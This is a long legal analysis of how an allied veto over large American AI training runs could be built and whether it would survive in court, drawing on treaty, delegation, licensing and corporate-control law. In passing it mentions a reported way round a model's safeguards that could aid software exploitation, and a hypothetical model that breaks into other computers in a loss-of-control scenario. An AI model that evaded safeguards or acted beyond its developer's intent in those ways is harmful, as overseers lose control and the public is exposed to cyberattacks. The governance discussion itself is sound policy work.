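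The parties can also "adjust" the Protocol's limits without a formal amendment, so the change does not go to the Senate. The case did not test this stronger power. If the parties fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can be enough, and the adjustment binds even countries that voted against it. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments the parties adopt, and it directs the EPA to speed up its schedule if they speed up theirs. NRDC and the EPA agreed that the 2004 decision was not an adjustment. If it had been, the court could not have avoided the constitutional question so easily, because Congress had explicitly adopted adjustments in advance.

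An AI treaty could use the same method to let its parties lower a computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The new threshold would be a general rule for every company rather than a decision about one training run in Texas.

Congress has sometimes been wary of leaving the schedule open. After the 1997 adjustment on methyl bromide, it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's timetable as it stood on October 21, 1998, and not to be stricter. In 2020 it passed a statute that itself sets an 85 percent reduction by 2036 in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. The Senate consented to the corresponding amendment to the Protocol two years later. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit rejected a nondelegation challenge to the 2020 statute, but that challenge concerned the EPA's discretion in distributing production allowances among companies.

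The court also did not decide in the 2006 case what would have happened if the parties had approved no methyl bromide at all. The EPA never exceeded the amounts the parties approved, so the judges did not have to say whether it could. A refusal would have left American producers under the ban, because the Clean Air Act required the EPA to end production. The refusal would not have needed any legal force of its own, which makes the ozone treaty a useful model for drafting an allied veto.

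### A World Court judgment in a Texas murder case

Two years later, the Supreme Court considered whether Texas had to obey an international court. José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row for his part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. A treaty on consular relations required the police to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they had not done this. When he later complained, Texas courts held that he should have raised the matter at his trial.

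Mexico took the United States to the World Court on behalf of Medellín and others. In 2004 the court ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican citizens and must review their convictions and sentences, even if state rules barred review as too late. President George W. Bush stated in a February 2005 memorandum that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the decision, but Texas refused.

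In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. Everyone agreed that the World Court's judgment bound the United States under international law, but Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, held that American courts did not have to apply it.

Roberts relied mainly on the wording of the treaties. In one, the United States had agreed to let the World Court hear such disputes, but that agreement did not itself require it to obey the court's decisions. The duty to obey came from the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with those decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act later, and noted that the Charter did not say the United States "shall" or "must" comply. The Charter's only remedy for noncompliance was an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He took this as evidence that the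 President and Senate had meant to keep the option of not complying.

The pause orders in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would face the same objection. Because the United States could veto them, a court might infer that they were not meant to bind American companies automatically.

The President's memorandum did not help Medellín either. The government argued that the treaties had implicitly authorized Bush to carry out the judgment. Roberts answered that only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. The Senate had consented to these treaties on the understanding that they would not have direct effect, so a president who gave them that effect was acting against its wishes. The older cases on presidents settling Americans' claims against foreign governments, such as the one on Iran, rested on a long practice that did not include ordering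 state courts to reopen criminal cases.

A president who wanted to honor an allied refusal would probably face the same obstacle. A treaty that was not self-executing would not authorize the President to order a company to stop training. The President could still use any power that a statute provided, because the Court left open other lawful ways to comply.

Justice Stephen Breyer and two others dissented because they thought the United States had already agreed to be bound and no further statute was necessary. But they would have decided judgment by judgment whether a statute was needed, and Breyer accepted that Congress was unlikely to want courts to enforce every politically sensitive decision automatically. The allies could not count on his approach, since few decisions would be more sensitive than halting a major AI project.

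Congress did not act in time to help Medellín, and Texas executed him in August 2008.

### What clear wording could change

In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court said that a treaty could give an international decision direct effect if this was "consistent with the Constitution." The treaty did not need to use a particular formula, but the Court wanted evidence in the text that the President and the Senate had intended this result. If the text lacked such evidence, Congress could give the decision effect by statute.

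As an example, Roberts cited a statute on investment disputes that requires American courts to enforce an international tribunal's money awards as if they were final judgments of a state court. Justice John Paul Stevens, agreeing with the result in a separate opinion, cited a clause in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that makes a special chamber's decisions on the seabed enforceable in each member country in the same way as decisions of that country's highest court. The United States has not joined that treaty, but the clause shows that negotiators can provide for direct effect in plain terms when they want it.

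The investment statute is a limited model for an allied veto because it covers only money. Roberts also mentioned that American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments that order someone to act or to stop acting. An allied refusal would amount to an order to stop, so a drafter could not simply rely on the usual rules for foreign judgments.

Stevens also suggested that Congress could make World Court judgments enforceable after a waiting period, which would give American officials time to intervene. He compared this to a statute that delays international fishing agreements for 120 days. An ally's refusal to allow a training run might similarly become enforceable after 30 days unless the President rejected it. Like a presidential right to cancel refusals, this would make the veto easier to defend but useless against a president determined to let the run go ahead.

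### Whether foreign decisions deserve a stricter rule

Congress often leaves broad decisions to American agencies, and courts rarely object. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should be more suspicious when the decision-maker is foreign or international.

According to *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, law professor Julian Ku wants a stricter nondelegation doctrine for international bodies, including a "super-strong clear statement" rule. Under a clear-statement rule, courts do not read a statute or treaty as doing something constitutionally sensitive unless its wording is plain. Curtis Bradley, also a law professor, would have courts presume that a treaty does not give an international body's decisions direct effect in American law.

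The result in *Medellín* was much what Bradley's presumption would suggest, but the justices did not formally adopt that presumption. The majority denied requiring a treaty to use special words, calling that description of its approach a caricature, and the other four justices rejected a presumption against direct effect.

McGinnis argues that the majority was still applying a rule very close to a clear-statement rule. He thinks this explains why the Court was stricter about the treaty's wording than in its earlier cases, and why it gave the President less freedom than in other disputes where foreign policy had displaced state law. Both make sense if the justices were worried about giving power to international officials. These officials work less openly than American ones and are harder to control, and other governments, some of them undemocratic, help choose them. If the President alone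 could approve such a transfer, it would be easier to make than an ordinary statute.

This account persuasively explains why the case came out as it did, although Roberts presented his opinion as ordinary treaty interpretation. The Harvard note adds some support by quoting Justice Scalia, who asked at oral argument whether the President and Senate together could take away the Court's responsibility to decide what American treaty obligations are.

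McGinnis's proposal that only an Article II treaty can authorize such delegations fits the methyl bromide case less well. The Senate had consented to the Montreal Protocol, and both houses had passed the statute that carried it out, yet the D.C. Circuit still saw serious constitutional problems. It worried in part that the parties' decisions would amount to treaty changes the Senate had never considered. In McGinnis's view, the Senate can consent once to a body that will make many later decisions. If the court's worry is sound, even a two-thirds Senate vote might not be enough to authorize an allied veto.

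Edward Swaine, another law professor, regards delegation to international bodies as a real constitutional issue but does not conclude that the Constitution generally forbids it. He also questions how much it matters that a decision lacks force in American courts, because a duty under international law can still change what the United States does. McGinnis replies that foreign governments affect the United States in many ways without making American law, and that courts can easily distinguish such effects from lawmaking.

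Both can point to the World Court's ruling on the Mexican prisoners. It had no legal force in Texas, as McGinnis would expect. But Stevens noted in his separate opinion that Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of another of the 51 men, Osbaldo Torres, and cited the ruling among his reasons. An ally's refusal could likewise persuade an American official who had no duty to follow it.

Kristina Daugirdas and the Harvard note both argue against a stricter nondelegation test for international bodies. Daugirdas argues that the doctrine does not prevent Congress from passing laws to carry out international delegations. The Harvard note observes that the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for delegating power too vaguely since 1935, because judges have found no workable way to decide how much discretion is too much. In 2025 the justices again required only an intelligible principle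 when they upheld a telephone subsidy program in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Many international delegations are also fairly narrow, and the note argues that extra suspicion of them could leave countries unable to solve shared problems such as ozone loss.

The note is most convincing as a criticism of the court's methyl bromide decision. The treaty parties were choosing permitted amounts of one pesticide, a much smaller task than many Congress gives to American agencies. The United States also took part in the parties' decision, which required consensus. The court probably would not have worried about delegation if Congress had left those amounts to a board of American scientists.

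An American board, however, is subject to controls that do not apply to an international body. Congress sets its budget, courts can review its decisions, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can usually dismiss its members. The Harvard note discusses only the nondelegation doctrine, not the rules on appointments. Since *Slaughter*, a court that treated the allies exactly like an American agency could accept the breadth of their power but still strike down the veto because no president could remove them.

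Scholars also disagree about whether the subject matters much in practice. Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle argue that significant international delegations are rare. McGinnis accepts that binding ones are still uncommon, but he points to the trade panels and expects more as countries try to manage cross-border problems. An allied veto over AI training would be an unusually large delegation.

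### If the treaty provides only that the allies "shall decide"

Suppose the treaty in the hypothetical Texas case contains only one sentence on the subject, under which the allies "shall decide" which large training runs go ahead. That sentence requires the allies to make a decision, but it does not require a company to obey or a court to enforce anything. It closely resembles the clause that let the ozone parties "decide to permit" production. The allies' lawyers would emphasize "shall" because it was one of the words Roberts found missing from the UN Charter.

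If Congress passed no statute, the company could probably start the run despite two refusals, though the United States might then be violating the treaty. A presidential order based only on the treaty would probably fail for the same reason Bush's memorandum did.

Suppose Congress copied the Clean Air Act with a statute that bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and lets the Secretary of Commerce license them "to the extent consistent with" the treaty. If two allies refused and the Secretary denied a company a license, the company would gain little by arguing that the allies' refusal is not law, because the ban would still apply. It would have to challenge the ban itself, or the allies' role in lifting it, on constitutional grounds.

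The result could be different if the Secretary granted the license despite the allies' refusals. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad wording, the allied decisions would be political commitments that no federal court could enforce against the Secretary. An opponent could answer that the EPA had stayed within the amounts the ozone parties approved, whereas the Secretary would be licensing what the allies had refused. A court might accept that distinction, because the methyl bromide case did not test it.

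Someone with standing would also have to bring the lawsuit. Randolph and his colleagues at first dismissed NRDC's case because the risk to its members seemed trivial. They changed their minds after experts put each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the EPA's rule at between one in 129,000 and one in 200,000, which implied two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. No one can make a comparable calculation for a single AI training run. The British government could try to sue, but it would still need a rule that an American court would enforce.

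A veto with this wording would therefore hold back a company much more reliably than it would hold back the American government.

Congress could remove the doubt about wording by providing that a refusal by two allies makes a training run unlawful, that the Secretary may not license the run, and that a federal court must stop it if an allied government or anyone harmed by the violation asks. That language would probably satisfy *Medellín*. It would also leave judges no narrower reading to adopt, so they would have to decide whether Congress can give foreign governments this power.

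## Statutes and agreements that could carry an allied veto

Congress and the President could choose among at least six forms of allied veto, and the choice would largely decide whether the veto survived in court. No court has ruled on any of these forms, so estimates of whether they would survive are based on related cases. Every form is assumed to cover only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which the law calls "covered training runs." In the Texas case, two of the three allies can block the run by refusing it.

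### A treaty that gives the allies the decision

The most direct form is an Article II treaty with a clause like this:

> No person in the territory of a Party may begin a covered training run after two designated Parties have objected in writing. The courts of each Party shall apply this Article directly, without further legislation.

The last sentence would probably satisfy *Medellín*, although only Congress could add criminal penalties. The allies would make the final decision, and the company would argue that foreign officials whom the President cannot overrule or dismiss were executing federal law against a private party, contrary to *Slaughter*. The allies would point out that the Appointments Clause covers only officers "of the United States," and that Canadians have voted on American dams since before the First World War.

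That addresses the appointments problem better than it addresses the loss of presidential control. The treaty would probably fail, though it would do somewhat better if it gave Americans the same power over British and Japanese training runs.

### A license that allied objections block

Congress could instead require a federal license and tie the hands of the official who issues it:

> The Secretary of Commerce may not license a covered training run while objections from two designated governments remain in effect.

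The United States could then refuse a training run on its own but would need allied consent to approve one. Congress already lets states block some federal permits this way. Under the Clean Water Act, a federal agency may not license a project that discharges into a state's waters if the state refuses to certify it. Washington State refused to certify a coal-export terminal on the Columbia River in 2017, and the developers never built it.

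This is the best precedent for the allies, because the President could not overrule Washington State either. But the state was protecting its own river under powers it would have without Congress, and its officials answer to American voters. Japan's only power over a data center in Texas would come from the statute. The Secretary would only be recording the allies' decision, so a court would probably strike this form down too.

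### A ban that allied consent lifts

> No person may carry out a covered training run in the United States unless at least two designated governments have consented in writing.

The allies would again make the final decision. Because Congress would impose the ban itself, they could argue that, like the neighbors in *Cusack*, they only lifted a restriction. The company would cite *Roberge* in response, since nothing in the text stops an ally from refusing consent in order to protect its own AI industry.

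This form has the best chance of those that let the allies decide, though it is still somewhat more likely to fail than succeed. The risk that the ban would stay in force without the consent provision could also discourage a company from suing.

### An objection that an American official can reject

A statute could give an American the last word in two ways. The difference lies in what happens if the official does nothing.

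> *Adoption:* An objection has no effect unless the Secretary adopts it by published order within 30 days.

> *Disapproval:* An objection takes effect after 30 days unless the President disapproves it.

The adoption rule is an advisory veto, and courts would almost certainly find it constitutional. The company could still ask a court to review the Secretary's reasons.

Under the disapproval rule, the company would argue that a president's silence is not a decision, so a foreign objection would become binding on its own. The government would reply that the President could have rejected the objection at any time during the 30 days. Congress uses a similar rule in trade law. When the International Trade Commission orders customs officers to keep out goods that infringe an American patent, the President has 60 days to disapprove. In August 2013 the Obama administration disapproved an order against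 some older iPhones and iPads, the first disapproval since 1987.

So a default can have considerable force even when a president can set it aside. The precedent is imperfect because the Commission is an American agency, but the disapproval rule would probably survive.

### A joint commission

> The Commission may prohibit a covered training run by a majority vote that includes most of the members appointed by the United States.

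The Senate would confirm the American members, and no training run could be stopped without their agreement. This would give the foreign members less power to block activity than the Boundary Waters Treaty, which lets either side's commissioners block a dam. The main constitutional risk would be protecting the American members from dismissal, because *Slaughter* would probably require that the President be able to dismiss them. If Congress left that protection out, the commission would probably survive a constitutional challenge.

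A president who wanted a training run to go ahead could fire the American members and leave their seats empty, because a refusal would require agreement from American members.

Congress could reverse the rule and require the commission's approval for each run, including the votes of most American members. Firing those members would then stop every run instead of allowing a blocked one to proceed. But if half the commission's members were foreign, they could also block a run by withholding their votes, and the objection to the treaty veto would apply again.

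### A promise to consult

> The United States intends to inform designated governments at least 30 days before a covered training run begins and to consider their views.

The words "intends to" make this a political promise rather than a legal duty. The President could make the promise alone, and it would survive any challenge because it would not require the company to do anything. A sole executive agreement could make the promise binding under international law, but it would still bind only the United States.

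If the President relied on such an agreement to order the company to stop, a court would almost certainly rule for the company. Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, notes that agreements based on the President's own authority face strict legal limits, and argues that a security agreement with Iraq near the end of George W. Bush's presidency clearly exceeded them.

Informal consultation already takes place. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, the United States and Britain reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5 model before its release in June 2026. But Anthropic had already trained the model when they reviewed it, so a similar review would come too late to stop the training run in Texas.

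| Form | Last word on a refusal | Main objection | Best reply | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty veto | Allies | No presidential control over people executing federal law | Canadian votes on American dams; foreign ministers are not US officers | Probably fails |
| License that objections block | Allies | The Secretary only records a foreign decision | States can block some federal permits | Probably fails |
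| Ban that consent lifts | Allies | No standard for refusing | Congress imposed the ban; allies only waive it | Uncertain, odds somewhat against it |
| Objection an official can reject | Secretary or President | Silence could give a foreign decision legal force | An American could have rejected it | Adoption almost certainly survives; disapproval probably does |
| Joint commission | American members | Any limit on the President's power to dismiss them | Let the President dismiss them | Probably survives |
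| Promise to consult | No one has new power to refuse | No authority to order the company to stop | It gives no such order | Survives as a promise only |

### What existing law allowed in late 2026

A president would have difficulty giving the allies a role without a new statute from Congress. No existing federal statute appears to let an official stop a training run simply because it is very large or could produce a dangerous model.

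President Trump's main order on frontier AI does not claim such a power. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The section on this framework expressly does not authorize a mandatory license for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, and development would include training.

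Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the President could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and that the order cites none.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department acted without a licensing system to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a more powerful Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, explains that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that could help users find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The company considered the problem narrow and said that people could get similar results from other models.

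The government lifted the restrictions within weeks. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, it reportedly did so after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and give the government access to its future models before release. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing and contradict the June order. The licensing claim is persuasive as a description of how companies now behave. But the claim of a contradiction goes too far, because the order's disclaimer covers only what that section authorizes and does not limit the Commerce Department's other powers.

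The directive took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to everyone who uses an AI model is much harder to justify. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

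Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing in its complaint that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in War on the Rocks). But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal theory plausible, at least for controlling the weights themselves.

Even if the directive was lawful, it would be a poor precedent for stopping the run in Texas. Nothing counts as an export until the company lets foreigners use the model or sends it abroad. A control on weights could stop employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from working on the model, and the company might struggle without them. But the rest of the staff could lawfully finish the run.

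Other statutes give the government some indirect ways to affect training. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues surveyed them in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) and concluded that a full AI licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

One candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President put defense contracts ahead of other work. In theory, the government could order so much of a data center's computing that the company had no capacity left for its own training run. But that would give the President use of the computing, which is close to what supporters of an allied veto want to prevent. Lawfare reports that Congress most recently extended the act through September 2026, so using it after that would require another renewal.

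During a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. It might reach a training run that a foreign company was paying for, but it is a poor fit for an American company using its own chips. According to Bullock and colleagues, a section of the Communications Act lets the President shut down certain electronic devices in an emergency, possibly including computers, though they think a president is unlikely to use it this way. The section is mainly about radio transmitters, so a judge would probably be skeptical of that use.

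In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a clearer power. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to slow or shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

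The bill is mainly about AI systems that misbehave. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario," when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. That might cover a partly trained model that broke into other computers, but it would not cover a well-behaved model whose owner planned to misuse it. In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) still called it dangerously unclear who would use such switches and when.

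Without a new statute, the President could promise to consult the allies, ask companies to cooperate, and perhaps require federal contractors to give notice of large runs. Sharing information may also be complicated. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

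### Why Congress would have to be explicit

A president could try to base an allied veto on one of these older statutes. The major questions doctrine would be a serious obstacle, because it requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a rarely used provision to shift the country's electricity away from coal.

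In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held six to three that IEEPA, a vague foreign-affairs statute, did not let the President impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt foreign affairs from it. The other three reached the same result through ordinary interpretation. The dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, so no majority supported using it.

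*Major Questions About International Agreements*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, examines how the major questions doctrine could affect American commitments abroad. A company could challenge an agreement itself or the President's authority to carry it out. Many agreements could be at risk because they rest on authority that Congress gave the President in advance. Hathaway estimated in 2009 that such agreements made up about 80 percent of America's international legal commitments.

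The article argues that courts should not apply the major questions or nondelegation doctrines to these agreements. Congress cannot write detailed instructions for a negotiation when it does not know what the other country will accept. If a court later struck down the agreement or the statute behind it, the United States might break its word and find future agreements harder to make. The Supreme Court has also long treated foreign relations differently from domestic policy.

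These arguments are strongest for details that have to be negotiated, such as which country inspects which site, and weaker for the basic decision to let foreign governments stop an American company's training run. Congress can authorize that power in one sentence before negotiations begin and leave the President to negotiate the rest. Authorizing it in advance would also be fairer to the allies, who would otherwise rely on a promise that a court might soon undo.

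A statute containing any of the sample clauses above would be clear enough. But it could still violate another constitutional rule, and it would not protect the allies' decisions if Congress had no power to authorize them.

### When the President is the danger

The forms of an allied veto most likely to survive a constitutional challenge leave the final decision to an American official, whom the President can usually dismiss. This works well enough if the danger comes from a reckless company, but badly if the allies are supposed to stop a president from using AI to seize power.

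A Center for American Progress article criticizing the Trump administration's secrecy gives two hypothetical examples. A president could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but deny it to the Democrats. Or the president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps because the president's family had invested in the competitor. A president willing to do either would have the same reasons to reject an allied objection.

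The forms that legally give the allies the final decision have a related weakness, because the executive branch would still have to enforce the law. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale of the app. A president could ignore two allied refusals in the same way.

Congress could reduce this risk by letting the allies, or Americans whom the run would harm, ask a federal court to stop the run. They would still have to show a concrete injury. But once a judge had issued an order, the company would be defying a court as well as the allies if it went ahead.

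### Making an override harder to abuse

The most modest restraint would be to require the President to publish reasons for rejecting an allied objection. The President could still decide either way, so this would be consistent with presidential control. But under *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), courts cannot review the President's own decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute they normally use to judge whether an agency acted reasonably, so a president could publish a weak explanation and wait out the criticism.

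Congress could make the same requirement more effective by giving the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence. The President could fire a Secretary who refused to overrule the allies, but the next Secretary would still need reasons that a judge could accept. Much of the evidence about a dangerous model would be classified, though, and judges tend to defer to the executive branch on national security.

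Requiring notice to Congress has done little to stop determined presidents. The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before firing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025, President Trump fired more than a dozen without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because the President could give notice and fire them again.

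Congress can also receive notice and object without changing the result. The President must normally notify Congress before large arms sales. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency and went ahead with about $8 billion in sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, without waiting for Congress to review them. Both houses voted to block some of the sales, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him.

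Since *Chadha*, neither house of Congress can cancel a presidential decision by itself. Hathaway considers that ruling one of the main reasons presidents gained so much control over international agreements. If Congress had to pass a new law to stop an override, the President could veto it. Notice might still give the public, the courts and the allies time to act.

A right to delay training runs would give the allies more power. Drug law already lets a private company, including a foreign one, hold up a federal license for much longer than most training runs take. If a generic manufacturer challenges a patent on a brand-name drug and the patent's owner sues within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration generally cannot give the generic final approval for 30 months, unless a court resolves the dispute sooner. Foreign drug makers such as Britain's AstraZeneca have used this rule, and the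 President cannot waive it.

An allied objection could similarly suspend a license for 90 days if the ally also filed a case in federal court. The comparison is inexact because a drug company is defending a patent that American law already gives it, but a short suspension supervised by a judge would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a permanent veto. The suspension might also be long enough to expose a president's plan, though a president could wait for it to end.

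Congress could also limit the grounds for an override. Under the Coastal Zone Management Act, a coastal state can object to a project that needs a federal permit. The Secretary of Commerce can overrule the state only by finding that the project is consistent with the act's purposes or necessary for national security. Secretaries have ruled both for and against the states.

A statute for training runs could combine several of these limits:

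> An objection suspends the license for 90 days if the objecting government seeks judicial review. The Secretary may overrule the objection only by publishing a finding, supported by evidence, that the run meets the safety standards in this Act.

This would probably be constitutional. Under *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the people who carry out the law, but they must still follow it. Congress can forbid the Secretary to license an unsafe run no matter who is President. The safety standards would have to be real ones that a careful developer could meet. If they made it practically impossible to overrule the allies, a court would treat the arrangement as a binding veto.

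If the suspension ended before the judge ruled, the company could finish the training run even if it later lost the case. If it lasted until every appeal was over, an ally with a weak case could delay a rival's model for years. A reasonable compromise would let the judge extend the suspension only if the ally was likely to win.

Even this version would leave a president some discretion, because a loyal Secretary could write a finding that looked sound and was hard to disprove without access to the model. The statute could give independent American testers that access, or let the allies' experts take part in the tests, so that the judge would have other evidence.

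None of these limits would help if the statute applied only to companies, because a president could have the Department of War train the model on government computers. Congress could extend the license requirement to federal agencies, but the President would then object as Commander in Chief as well as head of the executive branch. The Justice Department argued in 1996 that Congress could not even stop a president from placing American troops under foreign commanders. It would oppose much more strongly a statute that let foreign governments hold up a military project.

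## Vetoes that rest on contract, chip design or foreign territory

Allies could also gain a de facto veto over a training run, which needs no American statute or treaty. Apart from the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, the Constitution hardly ever limits what private companies do, and it does not bind the British government.

Under the state-action doctrine, the Constitution generally restricts the government, not private bodies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019), a private nonprofit that ran New York's public-access television channels suspended two producers after they made a film criticizing it. The producers said this violated their freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit. As Justia summarizes the opinion, a government license, contract or monopoly does not make a private body part of the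 government unless it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed. An AI developer with federal contracts would therefore remain private.

The answer can change if the government pushes a company into a decision. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require private railroads to give workers certain drug and alcohol tests. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, because officials had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear they wanted it. If the Commerce Department told the company to sign an agreement with the allies or lose its export licenses, the company could similarly argue that the government was responsible for the agreement.

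### Consent rights and special shares

The simplest private veto is a contract. The company promises not to start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP unless two of the three allies consent, and the allies offer something in return, such as cheap electricity or government business. If the company breaks the contract, the allies can sue, because American courts hear cases from foreign governments that the United States recognizes. But judges often award only money, so the allies would want a clause in which the company accepts a court order to stop the run.

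The company might reply that a judge's order is itself an act of government. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court accepted that argument and stopped state courts from enforcing agreements that kept Black families from buying homes. Later courts have mostly confined the ruling to racial discrimination. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) is closer to a dispute over AI training. Two newspapers had promised a political consultant anonymity and then printed his name. The Court held that the First Amendment did not bar him from recovering damages, because the law on promises applies to everyone and the newspapers had chosen to make theirs. Even if AI training counts as speech, a company that had freely agreed to wait would have a weak First Amendment defense.

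A special share, often called a golden share, is harder for the company to escape. Certain decisions need its holder's consent, even if the share carries no dividend and almost no ordinary votes. The US government received one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. It lets the President block decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or production out of the country. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use the share.

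An AI developer could issue a similar share to each ally. New managers could not easily cancel these shares, because the company's charter could require the allies' consent to any change in their rights. The managers might instead try to move the chips and staff to a new company, so the allies would also need a veto over selling the main assets.

Congress could cancel either arrangement. The Constitution's Contracts Clause stops states from impairing contracts but does not apply to Congress. *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935) concerned a law in which Congress cancelled promises to pay in gold. A bondholder with a $22.50 railroad coupon payable in gold demanded $38.10 because the dollar had lost value against gold. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4, reasoning that private parties cannot put a subject beyond Congress's reach by contract. The allies would lose the veto, though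 they might seek compensation.

A president acting alone would have less power. The Defense Production Act, if in force, protects a company from damages when obeying a government order makes it break another contract. That could excuse a company that trained a model for the Pentagon despite two allied refusals. A willing company might need little more than that protection, but one that opposed the project would have a contractual reason to resist. A president could also challenge the veto itself, using rules that Congress and federal agencies wrote to limit foreign control.

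### Rules on foreign control of American companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign acquisitions for risks to national security. The President can block a deal or order the buyer to undo it. The Committee's regulations (eCFR, *§ 800.208 Control*) define control to include the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised," and explicitly cover power that comes from a special share or a contract.

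The regulation's list of important matters includes substantial changes to research facilities, new lines of business and significant contracts. It does not include training runs, but it extends to anything similarly important, and few decisions matter more to an AI developer than whether it may train its next model. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company buys only nine percent of an American business but controls it because it also gets vetoes over matters such as dismissing senior executives.

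Dividing the veto among three allies might help, because no ally could stop a run alone. In another example, five foreign investors who together own half of a company control it if they have agreed to act together, but not if each decides independently. The allies could promise to vote separately, but the Committee would probably not believe them if they had negotiated the arrangement together and shared intelligence about each run.

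The Treasury Department also reviews some smaller investments that give a foreigner a role in a sensitive company's substantive decisions. Qualifying British investors are exempt from this review, but not from the review of investments that give them control. A contract that includes no shares is generally safer, because the Committee reviews acquisitions and investments, not ordinary commercial agreements.

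The review could also protect the allies, because once the Committee has cleared a deal, the government can generally reopen it only if the parties gave false information or seriously broke a condition of the approval. So a president who supported an allied veto could make it harder for the next president to challenge, at least under this law.

The rules for classified work are a bigger obstacle, because they cover contracts as well as shares. Under the eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under foreign control or influence if a foreigner has the power to direct its operations in a way that might expose classified information or harm its performance of a classified contract. The power counts even if the foreigner never uses it. The agency in charge must then treat the company as ineligible for access to classified information until the company fixes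 the problem, although a company that already has access may keep it during negotiations if no classified information is at risk. One listed remedy is to end the contract with the foreigner.

An allied veto that could stop a model meant for the Pentagon would affect a classified contract. The company could exempt classified projects from the veto or move them into a separate unit, and officials might accept that. But the exempt projects would include the ones most useful to a president who wanted to misuse AI.

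A separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government*, bars companies that a foreign government effectively controls from receiving defense contracts, or national-security contracts at the Department of Energy, if the work requires access to especially sensitive secrets. The Secretary of the relevant department decides whether a company is under such control, and can waive the ban if national security requires it. A hostile administration could therefore refuse these contracts until the company ended the veto, or a friendly one could grant the waiver.

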